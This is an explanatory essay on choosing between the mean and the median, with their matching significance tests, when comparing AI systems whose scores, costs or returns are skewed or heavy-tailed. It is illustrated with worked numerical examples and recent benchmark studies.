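# Mean or median: choosing the test statistic when system scores are skewed or heavy-tailed

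## What a test of two systems compares, and why skew matters

Researchers usually compare two AI systems by running both on the same set of questions or tasks and scoring every answer. A significance test helps them judge whether the gap between the two sets of scores is larger than chance would readily produce. The test uses a single number computed from the scores, and researchers have to choose which one. By convention, they use the difference between the two averages, or means. This does little harm when scores cluster around a middle value. But when a few scores are extreme, one system can have the higher mean while the other has the higher median, which is the middle score in order of size. The choice of number then decides which system appears better.

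According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), the prevailing practice is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better, without a statistical test. Chandrahas reanalysed a public comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 pairs among the nine models. Rankings of agents, which work through a task in many steps with software tools, look even less reliable. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, without counting any lead under two points, and found that 39 of the 45 pairs were too close to separate.

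### Item scores, paired differences and chance

An *item score* is the number that a metric gives one system on one test item, or in one run. It may be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the points an agent collects in a game, or the cost of the computing it used. Scores depend partly on chance, because the test could have contained other, equally good items and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these sources of variation data noise and prediction noise, and adds their variances to get the total. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. An analyst who does this has already chosen the mean over the median for each item, before running any statistical test.

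The *paired difference* on an item is system A's score minus system B's score on that same item:

$$d_i = A_i - B_i$$

Pairing helps because some items are hard for everybody. If A sits this year's exam and B sat last year's, B's better mark may only mean an easier paper; if both sit the same paper, that explanation drops out. Wang works out the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half. An analyst who treats the two models' scores as unrelated needs a gap of about 11 points before calling it significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per question lowers it to somewhere between 2 and 4. The reason is a standard identity:

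$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to score low on the same items, and this reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then cuts the variance by a third.

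The *test statistic* is the number a test computes from the sample to decide whether the systems differ. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that they do not. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The *false positive rate*, or Type I error rate, is how often a test reports a difference when its null hypothesis is true; with a threshold of 0.05, it should be 5%. *Power* is how often a test detects a difference that exists, and it grows with the number of items. In their paper on *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) point out that two systems almost never perform exactly alike, so a large enough test set will make even a trivial difference significant.

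The hypothesis that two systems "do not differ" can mean two things. It may mean that the systems are interchangeable, so that swapping their names on any item would not affect the distribution of scores. It may also mean only that their means are equal, even if one system's scores vary more than the other's. Interchangeable systems are as likely to differ by +5 as by −5, so the mean and median differences are both zero. When only the means are equal, the median difference can be far from zero, so a test that assumes interchangeable systems can give a low p-value.

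### Two tests of the mean

The *paired t test* is the standard treatment for two models on one set of items, and Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, takes it as the starting point before extending the analysis to larger groups of models. With $n$ items and a mean paired difference $\bar d$, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

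The numerator is the average lead of A over B. The denominator is the *standard error*, an estimate of how much that average would vary from one set of $n$ items to another. When $t$ is far from zero, the lead is large relative to its noise. The p-value comes from Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For large test sets, Miller compares the same ratio with the normal distribution, which gives a 95% interval of $\bar d$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the Central Limit Theorem, by which averages of many independent values are roughly normal. Miller gives its conditions as a large number of questions and scores with finite variance.

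The *bootstrap* replaces the theorem with brute computation. It estimates how much a statistic varies by recomputing it on samples redrawn from the data. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, set out a version called the shift method, which for a difference in means goes like this:

1. Compute the mean paired difference $\bar d$ on the $n$ items.
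2. Draw $n$ items at random from those same $n$ items, with replacement, so that some items come up twice or more and others not at all. Keep the two systems' scores on each item together.
3. Compute the mean paired difference of the redrawn sample and store it.
4. Repeat the drawing many times. Smucker and colleagues did it 100,000 times.
5. Slide the whole collection of stored means along until it centres on zero, where the null hypothesis puts it.
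6. Take as the p-value the share of shifted means that lie at least as far from zero as $\bar d$, in either direction.

Sliding the collection assumes that the means would scatter in the same shape if the null hypothesis were true. Skewed data make that assumption less reliable, just as they make the t test less reliable. A major advantage of the bootstrap is that any statistic can replace the mean in steps 1 and 3. In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Koehn (2004) used it for BLEU, a translation metric based on word sequences shared with a human reference translation, and found it could give assurance about differences on test sets of only 300 sentences. The t formula does not apply to BLEU for a whole test set because that score is not an average of sentence scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain mean.

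### The statistic and its target

Both procedures estimate the mean difference over all the items that might have been in the test. This target is the *estimand*, which *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines as the population quantity one wants to estimate. The test statistic is computed from the sample. One can easily change the estimand without noticing. Huang compares two SWE-bench entries with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788, which show which entry solved more of the released tasks. Counting every code repository equally would require reweighting the same results, and the order under one weighting is no evidence of the order under the other.

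*Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), a paper on scoring optimisation software, treats the arithmetic mean as the natural summary of expected performance and adds that medians and trimmed means answer different questions. Smucker and colleagues recommend testing the same statistic that is reported. In one of their examples, two search engines had mean scores of 0.258 and 0.206 on 50 topics from TREC, a long-running evaluation of retrieval systems. The difference in means was significant, with a p-value of 0.015 from the t test and 0.011 from the bootstrap. The sign test, which considers only how many topics each engine won (29 of 50 for the leader), gave 0.32. Across many pairs of engines, p-values for the difference in medians also disagreed with those for the difference in means. The test sets of 2007 were small and the metrics are dated, but the lesson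 still holds because it follows from how the statistics are calculated.

In a symmetric population the mean and the median are equal, provided the mean exists, so swapping one statistic for the other changes only the precision of the estimate. In a skewed population the two usually differ, so the swap also changes the quantity being estimated.

### Skewness and heavy tails

*Skewness* measures lopsidedness. For a sample of paired differences it is

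$$g_1 = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(d_i-\bar d)^3}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(d_i-\bar d)^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives the large ones more weight, so a long right tail makes the sum positive and a long left tail makes it negative. The denominator removes the units. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero, but an asymmetric one can too, since a long thin tail on one side can balance a short thick one on the other.

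The mean usually lies on the side of the longer tail, as textbooks often teach, but there are exceptions. In a worked example from Zhu, Mak and colleagues, the paired differences have a skewness of −0.26, which should put the mean below the median, but the mean is 0.0041 and the median is 0.0007. An analyst who wants to know how far apart the two are should compute both.

The skewness of the differences matters for a paired test, and it can be much smaller than the skewness of the item scores. Suppose both systems' costs have the same long right tail because each system occasionally runs up a very large bill. Subtracting one system's costs from the other's produces extreme differences in both directions, roughly in balance. The differences become skewed when one system's extreme costs are more frequent or larger than the other's.

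A distribution can have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are common, without being skewed. In the strict sense, a heavy tail is one in which extreme values are so likely that the variance, or even the mean, is infinite. Miller's condition then fails, and the sample mean can keep jumping however many items the analyst adds. Most engineers use the term more loosely, for any tail with far more extreme values than a normal distribution would have. A finite sample always has a finite variance, so nobody can tell from the data alone whether the strict sense applies.

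Metrics with a bounded scale cannot produce strictly heavy tails. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and so does BLEU (or from 0 to 100, by another convention). On a 0-to-1 scale, a paired difference lies between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1. Bounded scores can still be skewed. For example, the right-or-wrong scores of a system that is right 95% of the time have a skewness of about −4.

Other metrics have no built-in upper limit. Cost, latency (the time a system takes to respond), tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and return (the total points an agent earns in a game) can all reach many times their usual value. Ratios to a baseline can become very large when the baseline score is small. For example, a score of 40 against a baseline of 0.5 gives a ratio of 80. Budgets and time limits do cap cost and latency, but often at a level so high that the cap has little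 effect on an ordinary sample.

The mean of such a metric can be many times its median. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. The mean cost of a session was $9.70, about 16 times the median of $0.61, and the most expensive 1% of sessions cost $178 or more. Calls to outside tools that lasted over a minute made up 4% of all such calls but 85% of the time spent on them. The sessions were the developers' everyday work, not a controlled comparison, so they show how these metrics are distributed but not which agent is cheaper.

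Costs can be heavy-tailed in controlled runs too. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) covers eight models with four runs each on 500 coding tasks. Cost per task had a heavy right tail, and the most expensive tasks also varied most between runs. The most expensive run of a task typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) reports that two runs of the same task can differ by as much as thirtyfold in tokens used.

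### Eleven items on which the mean and the median disagree

A small invented example shows the conflict in full. Systems A and B face eleven items, higher scores are better, and the paired differences, A minus B, are

1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, −12, −20.

A does better on nine items, by 21 points in all. On the other two it loses 32. The mean difference is −11/11 = −1, so on the mean B is ahead. The median difference is +2, so on the median A is ahead, and A also has nine wins out of eleven. The skewness is about −1.8. (Programs that apply a small-sample correction print −2.1 for the same data.)

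The standard deviation of the differences is 7.68 and the standard error is 2.32, so the t test gives t = −0.43 and, with 10 degrees of freedom, a p-value of about 0.7. The bootstrap test of the mean also gives a p-value of about 0.7. B's lead on the mean is therefore small relative to the noise, but this doesn't show that the systems are equal, because the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about −6 to +4. Almost all that width comes from two items, with differences of −12 and −20. Deleting the −12 changes the mean to +0.1, and deleting the −20 instead changes it to +0.9, so either deletion puts A ahead.

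Suppose the scores are dollars earned on eleven jobs. Someone who gives all eleven to A earns 11 dollars less than with B, but someone who gives A one of these jobs at random has a nine in eleven chance of earning more than with B. The two statements are consistent, and no calculation on the scores can show which one should count.

### The median of differences is not the difference of medians

Anyone who opts for the median has a further choice to make. One can take the middle value of the paired differences, the *median of differences*, or take each system's median score and subtract. For means the two routes always lead to the same place. For medians they need not, and they can even disagree about the winner, as five more invented items show:

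| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 7.2 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 7.4 | 7 |
| B minus A | +1 | +1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | +0.2 | +1 |

B wins four of the five items, has the higher mean, and has a median difference of +1 in its favour. But its median score is three points lower than A's, because item 3, the only item B loses, has the median score for both systems.

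Addanki and Bhandari (2024), in *Limits of Approximating the Median Treatment Effect*, studied the same gap in experiments where each person receives either a treatment or a control. In their example, restated for two systems, A is right on two thirds of the questions and B is right on one third. If B's correct answers all fall on questions that A also gets right, the difference is 0 on two thirds of the questions and 1 on the rest, so the median difference is 0. If instead each system is right exactly where the other is wrong, the difference is 1 on two thirds and −1 on one third, so the median difference is 1. The mean difference is one third in both cases. They proved that no method can recover the median difference from the two separate sets of results, because the median difference depends on how the results are paired person by person.

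Benchmarks avoid this problem because both systems answer every item, but analysts need the item scores to pair the results. If a leaderboard publishes only one median per system, readers can calculate the difference of medians but not the median of the differences. A claim that A is better "on the median" therefore needs to specify which of the two was used, and either could mislead a reader of the five-item table.

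Analysts take four positions on data like the eleven differences. Some switch to the median when the scores are skewed, while others keep the mean and include the extreme scores. A third group takes a middle course and trims the scores, most often by reporting the *interquartile mean*, which is the mean of the middle half of the scores. A fourth group ignores the size of the differences and reports the *win rate*, the share of items on which one system scores higher than the other. Much of the disagreement is about whether an extreme score represents real behaviour that a user would meet, a faulty measurement, or a quirk of the scoring scale. The rest is about how unstable the sample mean is when extremes are present, and which tests keep to their stated false positive rate on such data.

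## The case for switching to the median when scores are skewed

Analysts who switch to the median want a comparison to describe what usually happens. When scores are skewed, the mean can be far from every individual score. In the eleven-item example, the mean difference is −1, but no item's difference lies between −12 and +1. The median difference is +2, and three items have exactly that difference.

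These analysts also argue that the median is more stable. When scores have heavy tails, a few extreme values largely determine the mean of each sample, so two test sets of the same kind can have quite different means. The median is barely affected, because making an extreme value more extreme does not change which value is in the middle. Zhu and colleagues make both arguments in their paper on NLPStatTest. Zhu's master's thesis, *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing* (2020), offers the median as a more robust alternative to comparing average performance.

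Anyone who cares about the typical score has a reason to want the median itself. The instability of the sample mean is only a reason to distrust it as an estimate, and someone who has to pay the average cost still needs to know that average, however noisy the estimate.

### The rule in NLPStatTest

NLPStatTest turns the argument into a procedure that anyone can run by uploading two columns of scores:

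1. The user groups the items into evaluation units, which are sets of items that share one score. A unit can be a single item. For larger units, the user chooses the mean or the median of the items' scores.
2. The software subtracts one system's unit scores from the other's and computes the skewness of the differences.
3. If the skewness lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the software classes the differences as roughly symmetric and recommends the mean. Beyond 0.5 in either direction it classes them as slightly skewed, and from 1 upwards as highly skewed. In both cases it recommends the median.
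4. If the differences are roughly symmetric, the software also runs a Shapiro-Wilk test for normality. It skips this step for skewed differences, which cannot be normal.
5. The software lists suitable tests: the t test if the differences look normal, and otherwise *non-parametric* tests, which do not assume a normal distribution.

Zhu and colleagues took the thresholds of 0.5 and 1 from a 1979 statistics textbook by M. G. Bulmer and call them a rule of thumb. The *Shapiro-Wilk test* uses the statistic

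$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

where $d_{(1)}, d_{(2)}, \dots$ are the differences in ascending order. The weights $a_i$ come from the positions that the sorted values of a normal sample take on average. $W$ is close to 1 when the sample looks normal, and a low $W$ gives a small p-value.

The eleven differences have a skewness of −1.8, so the rule classes them as highly skewed and recommends the median. Without the −12 and the −20, the skewness is 0.09, and the rule would recommend the mean. Those two items therefore cause the switch to the median, which does not depend on how large their differences are.

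The rule recommends the mean for Zhu and colleagues' worked example, although the mean there is about six times the median (both are much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.11). The rule can also miss heavy tails. If one system's very bad scores balance the other's, the differences count as roughly symmetric and the analyst keeps the mean, even though the sample mean is then unstable.

### How to test a median

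The simplest method is the *sign test*. If the median difference is zero and no item is tied, each item is as likely to favour A as B, like a fair coin. A won nine of the eleven items. The chance of nine or more heads in eleven tosses, doubled to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour, is

$$p = 2\cdot\frac{\binom{11}{9}+\binom{11}{10}+\binom{11}{11}}{2^{11}} = \frac{2\,(55+11+1)}{2048} = 0.065$$

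This is just short of significance at the 0.05 threshold. Ten wins would have given 0.012.

The same coin-tossing argument gives a confidence interval for the median. Sort the differences and take the interval from the $k$-th smallest to the $k$-th largest. It misses the population median only if fewer than $k$ of the items fall on one side of that median, so its coverage is at least

$$1 - 2\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\Big/2^{n}$$

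For the eleven items, $k=3$ gives an interval from 1 to 3 with 93.5% coverage. Coverage of at least 95% requires $k=2$, which gives an interval from −12 to 3 with 98.8% coverage. No coverage between these two is available, because the interval can only end at observed values. With so few items, even the median's interval can extend to an extreme score.

The sign test makes no use of how large each difference is. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses part of that information, the order of the sizes. The steps are:

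1. Drop any differences of zero and rank the rest by absolute size, starting from 1. Tied values share the average of their ranks, a convention that *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI models, also describes. Here the two 1s get rank 1.5 each, the three 2s get 4, the three 3s get 7, and the 4, the −12 and the −20 get 9, 10 and 11.
2. Add up the ranks of the positive differences: $W_+ = 3 + 12 + 21 + 9 = 45$.
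3. Add up the ranks of the negative differences: $W_- = 10 + 11 = 21$.
4. Compare $W_+$ with its average under the null hypothesis, $n(n+1)/4 = 33$. Its variance is $n(n+1)(2n+1)/24 = 126.5$, which a correction for ties lowers to 125.4.

The gap of 12 is 1.07 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.28. The evidence for A looks weaker than in the sign test because B's two wins have the highest ranks.

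Papers differ on the null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon test. *TRIAGE* describes it as a median difference of zero, and *Robot Trajectories Comparison* as differences distributed symmetrically about zero. These are equivalent if the population of differences is symmetric. But an analyst who chooses the test because the differences are skewed can't assume symmetry, so a low p-value may reflect the skew rather than a nonzero median.

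The *Hodges-Lehmann estimate* accompanies the Wilcoxon test and measures the size of the difference as the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. If each difference is also paired with itself, the eleven items give 66 averages, 45 positive and 21 negative, which match $W_+$ and $W_-$. The median of these averages is 2. Zhu and colleagues leave out the self-pairs, which gives 55 averages and again a median of 2. In this example the estimate equals the plain median of the differences, but in a skewed population the two can estimate different values.

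A's lead is not significant under any of these tests, and B's is not significant under the t test. More data would not settle which system is better. If the same pattern of differences continued over 220 items, B's lead would be significant under the t test (p of about 0.045), while A's would be far more significant under the sign test, with 180 wins out of 220.

### Medians in recent evaluations

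Some recent benchmarks use the median for their headline figure. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, which measures how much unnecessary text chatbots produce when a short answer is enough. Its 304 prompts are unclear or empty messages, simple factual questions and requests for one line of code. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer, or zero if there is no excess. Because a few responses are extremely long, YapBench takes the median for each type of prompt and then averages the three medians. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy of 76 models, at 22.7 characters.

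The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that redraws the prompts within each type 1,000 times. Some are wide, such as 51.2 ± 20.6 for GPT-4 in third place and 66.3 ± 40.8 for GLM-4.7 in fourth. A median can be unstable too, for instance when a model's answers form a short group and a long group and the middle of the list lies near the gap. The bootstrap can also slightly overstate its coverage in small samples. For the eleven differences, it gives a 95% interval from 1 to 3, but the exact calculation puts that interval's coverage at 93.5%.

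Ranking systems by their medians scores each system independently, as *Better than Average* (2021) points out. Readers who compare two models on this leaderboard are therefore subtracting medians, and the median of the paired differences could favour the lower-ranked model.

Borisov and colleagues use the mean rather than the median for YapTax, the cost of excess text per 1,000 prompts, since a bill can't be predicted from the median. They also recommend percentiles from the long tail to describe the worst bursts of text. Their work therefore supports using the median to summarize the typical response, but not for every purpose.

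*FLARE* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, without using labelled data. Each of eight models gets seven scores, one for how well its output predicts that of each other model, and these have to be combined into one. Jiang and colleagues combined them with the median, the mean and a trimmed mean, and compared the resulting rankings with rankings from labelled tasks on 11 datasets. The average Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.70 with the median, 0.52 with the mean and 0.56 with the trimmed mean. They attribute the gap to a few unusual partner models, whose scores distort the mean and have little to do with the quality of the model under evaluation.

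The median did worse on some datasets. On Philo-STS, a dataset of philosophical sentence pairs, the mean reached 0.62 and the median 0.43, and on a set of arXiv abstracts from 2025, the trimmed mean beat the median by 0.84 to 0.76. The median's advantage also nearly disappears with Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks. By that measure the median reaches 0.56 and the mean 0.54, with the mean ahead on six of the 11 datasets. Each correlation is based on only eight models. Most importantly, the experiment tests aggregation, the combining of several scores into one. It shows that the median can filter out irrelevant extremes, but this does not help decide whether one system's lead over another is due to chance.

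*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median in a similar way to combine three judges' scores for each result, so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot determine the score. Using the mean instead would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the two categories that depend most on professional judgement. These differences do not show which score is more accurate.

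### Whether a median leaderboard is harder to rig

Extreme scores have little influence on the median, so a median leaderboard might resist manipulation. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* by calculating how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to move the model to first place. They assumed, in the developer's favor, that training on a task raises the model's score on it to the maximum and leaves its other scores unchanged.

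When a benchmark uses the mean, every point gained counts, and the developer trains on the tasks with the most room for improvement. With the median, the model only needs to match the best rival's median on about half of the tasks, so the developer trains on just enough tasks to get there. That is at most 29 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and 12 of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

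| Leaderboard | Models | Tasks | Mean | Median | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22 | 57 | 16 | 23 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,507 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 22 |

The last three columns give the number of tasks a developer would need in order to rig a typical model's ranking under each rule. The median is harder to rig than the mean on MMLU but very slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard, where at least half of the models are already at the cap of 12. Ranking by mean win rate is much harder to rig on both benchmarks. A model's win rate on a task is the share of rivals it matches or beats, and this is averaged over tasks. These results give little support for switching to the median.

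### Right-or-wrong scores, ties and lost information

The median is nearly useless for scores of 0 and 1. Any system that answers more than half of the questions correctly has a median score of 1, whether its accuracy is 51% or 99%. The median of the paired differences does not solve the problem, because that median is zero unless one system beats the other on more than half of the items.

Suppose two systems, A and B, answer 1,000 questions. Only A is right on 60, only B is right on 20, and they tie on the other 920. A leads by four percentage points, with a t statistic of about 4.5, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences have a skewness of 1.4, so the NLPStatTest rule would recommend the median. But the median difference is 0, and so are both ends of its confidence interval.

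An analyst can still drop the ties and use the sign test, which gives a p-value below 0.0001 for 60 wins out of 80. On right-or-wrong scores, this is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. Without the ties, it tests whether wins are more common than losses rather than whether the median difference is zero.

Zhu and colleagues restrict their toolkit to numerical data and leave out McNemar's test. A user could get numerical data by grouping the questions into evaluation units, as they did with translation scores, putting 15 sentences in each unit. But averaging over 15 independent items divides the skewness by the square root of 15, which reduces it from 1.4 to 0.36 in the example above. The rule would then recommend the mean, so the choice of statistic would depend on the unit size the analyst picked.

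Even with finely graded scores, the median discards a lot of information. If the worst difference in the eleven-item example were −2,000 instead of −20, the median would still be +2, and the p-values of the sign test and the Wilcoxon test would not change. Gordienko and colleagues cite two complaints from earlier work: that the median leaves out too much information, and that it cannot separate models with the same median. Supporters can answer the first complaint by reporting tail percentiles next to the median, as Borisov and colleagues recommend, but they then no longer have a single statistic for picking a winner.

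### Choosing the test after seeing the scores

Small samples give unreliable estimates of skewness. For samples of $n$ values from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the sample skewness is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6(n-2)}{(n+1)(n+3)}}$$

In samples of 11 items from a normal population, the standard deviation of the sample skewness is 0.57, so roughly a third of samples would have skewness beyond the ±0.5 threshold and lead the analyst to use the median, even though the population is symmetric. With 100 items the standard deviation is 0.24, and about 4% of samples would cross the threshold.

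Normality tests are most likely to reject normality in large samples, where departures from it matter least. In a simulated example from *Against normality testing* (Frumento, 2023), a visibly lopsided sample of 25 values passes the Shapiro-Wilk test (p = 0.116), while a sample of 1,000 values with an almost perfect bell shape fails it (p = 0.002). Frumento then tested 292 real variables from a standard collection of datasets. The test rejected normality for 24% of those with 30 values or fewer and 72% of those with more than 50.

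Researchers still choose tests by checking for normality first. *SciCom Wiki* (2025), which evaluates a digital library for science videos and podcasts, used the Shapiro-Wilk test to choose the method for each of five tasks. It used a Wilcoxon test for the four tasks that failed and a t test for the one that passed. One of the four failed with $W$ = 0.873 and a p-value of 0.046, and the task that passed had $W$ = 0.905. Two tasks in the same study therefore have p-values for different hypotheses because of a small difference in $W$.

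Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, simulated how such a preliminary test, or pretest, affects the false positive rate. They drew two independent groups from the same distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. If both groups passed a Shapiro-Wilk test, they ran a t test. Otherwise they ran the Mann-Whitney U test, a rank-based test for unpaired groups. For groups of 30 from a strongly skewed (exponential) distribution, the t test had a false positive rate of 4.7% when run on every sample, but between 10.8% and 17.0% on the samples that had passed the pretest, depending on how strict the pretest was. A skewed population yields normal-looking samples only by chance, and those samples represent it poorly.

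The procedure as a whole did much better, with a false positive rate between 4.7% and 5.6% in every condition tested, because few skewed samples pass the pretest when the groups are large enough for the damage to be serious. This is the best defense of the NLPStatTest approach, and it softens the warning in the review *Statistical Conclusion Validity* that testing assumptions first severely affects error rates.

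The reply only goes so far. Since Rochon and colleagues drew both groups from the same distribution, the groups had equal means and equal medians, and either test was a fair test of "no difference". Two AI systems can have equal means and different medians. Switching then replaces a true null hypothesis with a false one, and an analyst who reports the result as a difference in average performance will often be wrong. (*Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) found that for asymmetric differences with a mean of zero, the Wilcoxon test rejects more often as the sample grows.)

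The remedy is to choose the statistic before seeing the scores. Rochon and colleagues suggest using earlier trials or pilot studies to learn about the distribution. Frumento would drop the pretest and use rank-based tests by default, except for very small samples or symmetric data without outliers, because they lose little power on normal data and can gain a lot on skewed data. But Frumento adds that these tests have a different null hypothesis from the t test, and that anyone who wants to compare means should use the t test. An analyst who wants the median because they care about typical performance can say so in advance and doesn't need a skewness threshold.

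## The case for keeping the mean

Analysts who keep the mean think about the person who will use the system many times. That person pays for every task and collects every result, including the extreme ones. The total over $n$ tasks is always $n$ times their mean, whatever the shape of the distribution:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i = n\,\bar A$$

A company that plans to run 100,000 tasks can multiply the mean cost per task by 100,000 to get a budget. By the law of large numbers, the average cost of those tasks will be close to the population mean if that mean is finite. The median has no such formula because it ignores how large the extreme costs are.

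Means also let a total cost be split into parts, because the means of the parts add up to the mean total, which is not generally true of medians. In the TraceLab data on coding sessions, Zhu and colleagues split each session's cost into rereading the earlier conversation, reading new text and writing output. The mean costs are $5.77, $2.83 and $1.09, which add up to the mean session cost of $9.70, apart from rounding. The medians are $0.17, $0.24 and $0.16, which add up to $0.57, but the median session cost $0.61. The medians would also mislead a manager who wants to cut the bill, because reading new text has the largest median while rereading accounts for 59.5% of all spending.

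The mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the means, so readers who have only two published means can work out the mean paired difference, though not its standard error. Mean differences also add across pairs of systems. If A's mean is 2 points above B's and B's is 3 above C's, A's is 5 above C's. Median differences can instead form a cycle. Suppose that on three items A scores 3, 1 and 2, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. The median difference is +1 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, although all three means are 2.

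The argument for the mean depends on the sum of the scores being meaningful, as it is for dollars, tokens and hours. The argument is weaker for 1-to-5 quality ratings, because it is less clear what their total represents.

### A cheaper typical task and a larger bill

A cost is *lognormal* when its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, then

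$$\text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2} = \text{median}\times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

The mean is higher than the median because equal steps up and down on the log scale are unequal in dollars. With a median of $1.00 and $\sigma$ = 1.5, a task one standard deviation above the median costs $4.48, which is $3.48 more than the median, and a task one standard deviation below costs $0.22, which is only $0.78 less.

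Consider two invented systems with equal success rates and lognormal costs:

| | Median cost | $\sigma$ | Mean cost | Expected bill for 1,000 tasks | Share of spending on the most expensive tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 1.5 | $3.08 | $3,080 | 59% |
| B | $1.50 | 0.5 | $1.70 | $1,700 | 22% |

Over a thousand tasks, A costs 81% more than the other system, even though it is cheaper on the typical task and, if the two systems' costs vary independently, on about 60% of individual tasks. The expected gap is $1,380 and the standard deviation of A's total cost is about $280, so A is very unlikely to come out cheaper by chance.

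### What a median leaves out of a budget

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke in on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost per solve of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and a cost of about $50 for the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs.

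The median is a sensible measure of how cheaply an attacker could break in once, but a security team that wants to run the test 100 times can't calculate its bill from it. A median of $168 implies that the 12 runs cost at least about $1,180 in total, the equivalent of seven runs at that price, but it implies no upper limit. If the five most expensive runs cost $2,000 each instead of $200, the median would be the same, but the total would be $9,000 higher. A median over successful runs also leaves out the cost of any unfinished attempts.

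Using the median to estimate a total can produce a large error. In TraceLab, multiplying the median session cost by the 4,265 sessions gives about $2,600, but the sessions cost about $40,400 at list prices.

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) ran five models on 100 programming problems in each of four languages. They report median output tokens, arguing that a few hard problems inflate the mean. But they include failed attempts, because users get no refund for those. A defender of the mean would apply the same reasoning to the hard problems, since users pay for those too.

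Wu and colleagues also compare languages on the same problems and find that OCaml takes 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens as Python, depending on the model. Ratios like these normally come from averaging logarithms, and reflect typical values rather than totals. Averaged this way, system A in the table above is a third cheaper than system B.

### Rare failures in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and its score is the total reward, or return. Training the same algorithm with a different *seed*, the number that determines the program's random choices, produces a different agent, sometimes a much worse one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and its agents to individual animals, so a claim about the algorithm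 has to cover all the agents it produces.

Much of Patterson and colleagues' evidence concerns DQN, an algorithm from 2013 that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action. They found rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, where the agent should land a spacecraft, some agents flew away and collected huge penalties until the time limit stopped them. In Cliff World, some agents stayed stuck in a corner in every attempt, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Patterson and colleagues consider these failures part of DQN's performance, so they object to discarding the failed runs, whether by hand or through the interquartile mean, and advise against replacing them with new seeds.

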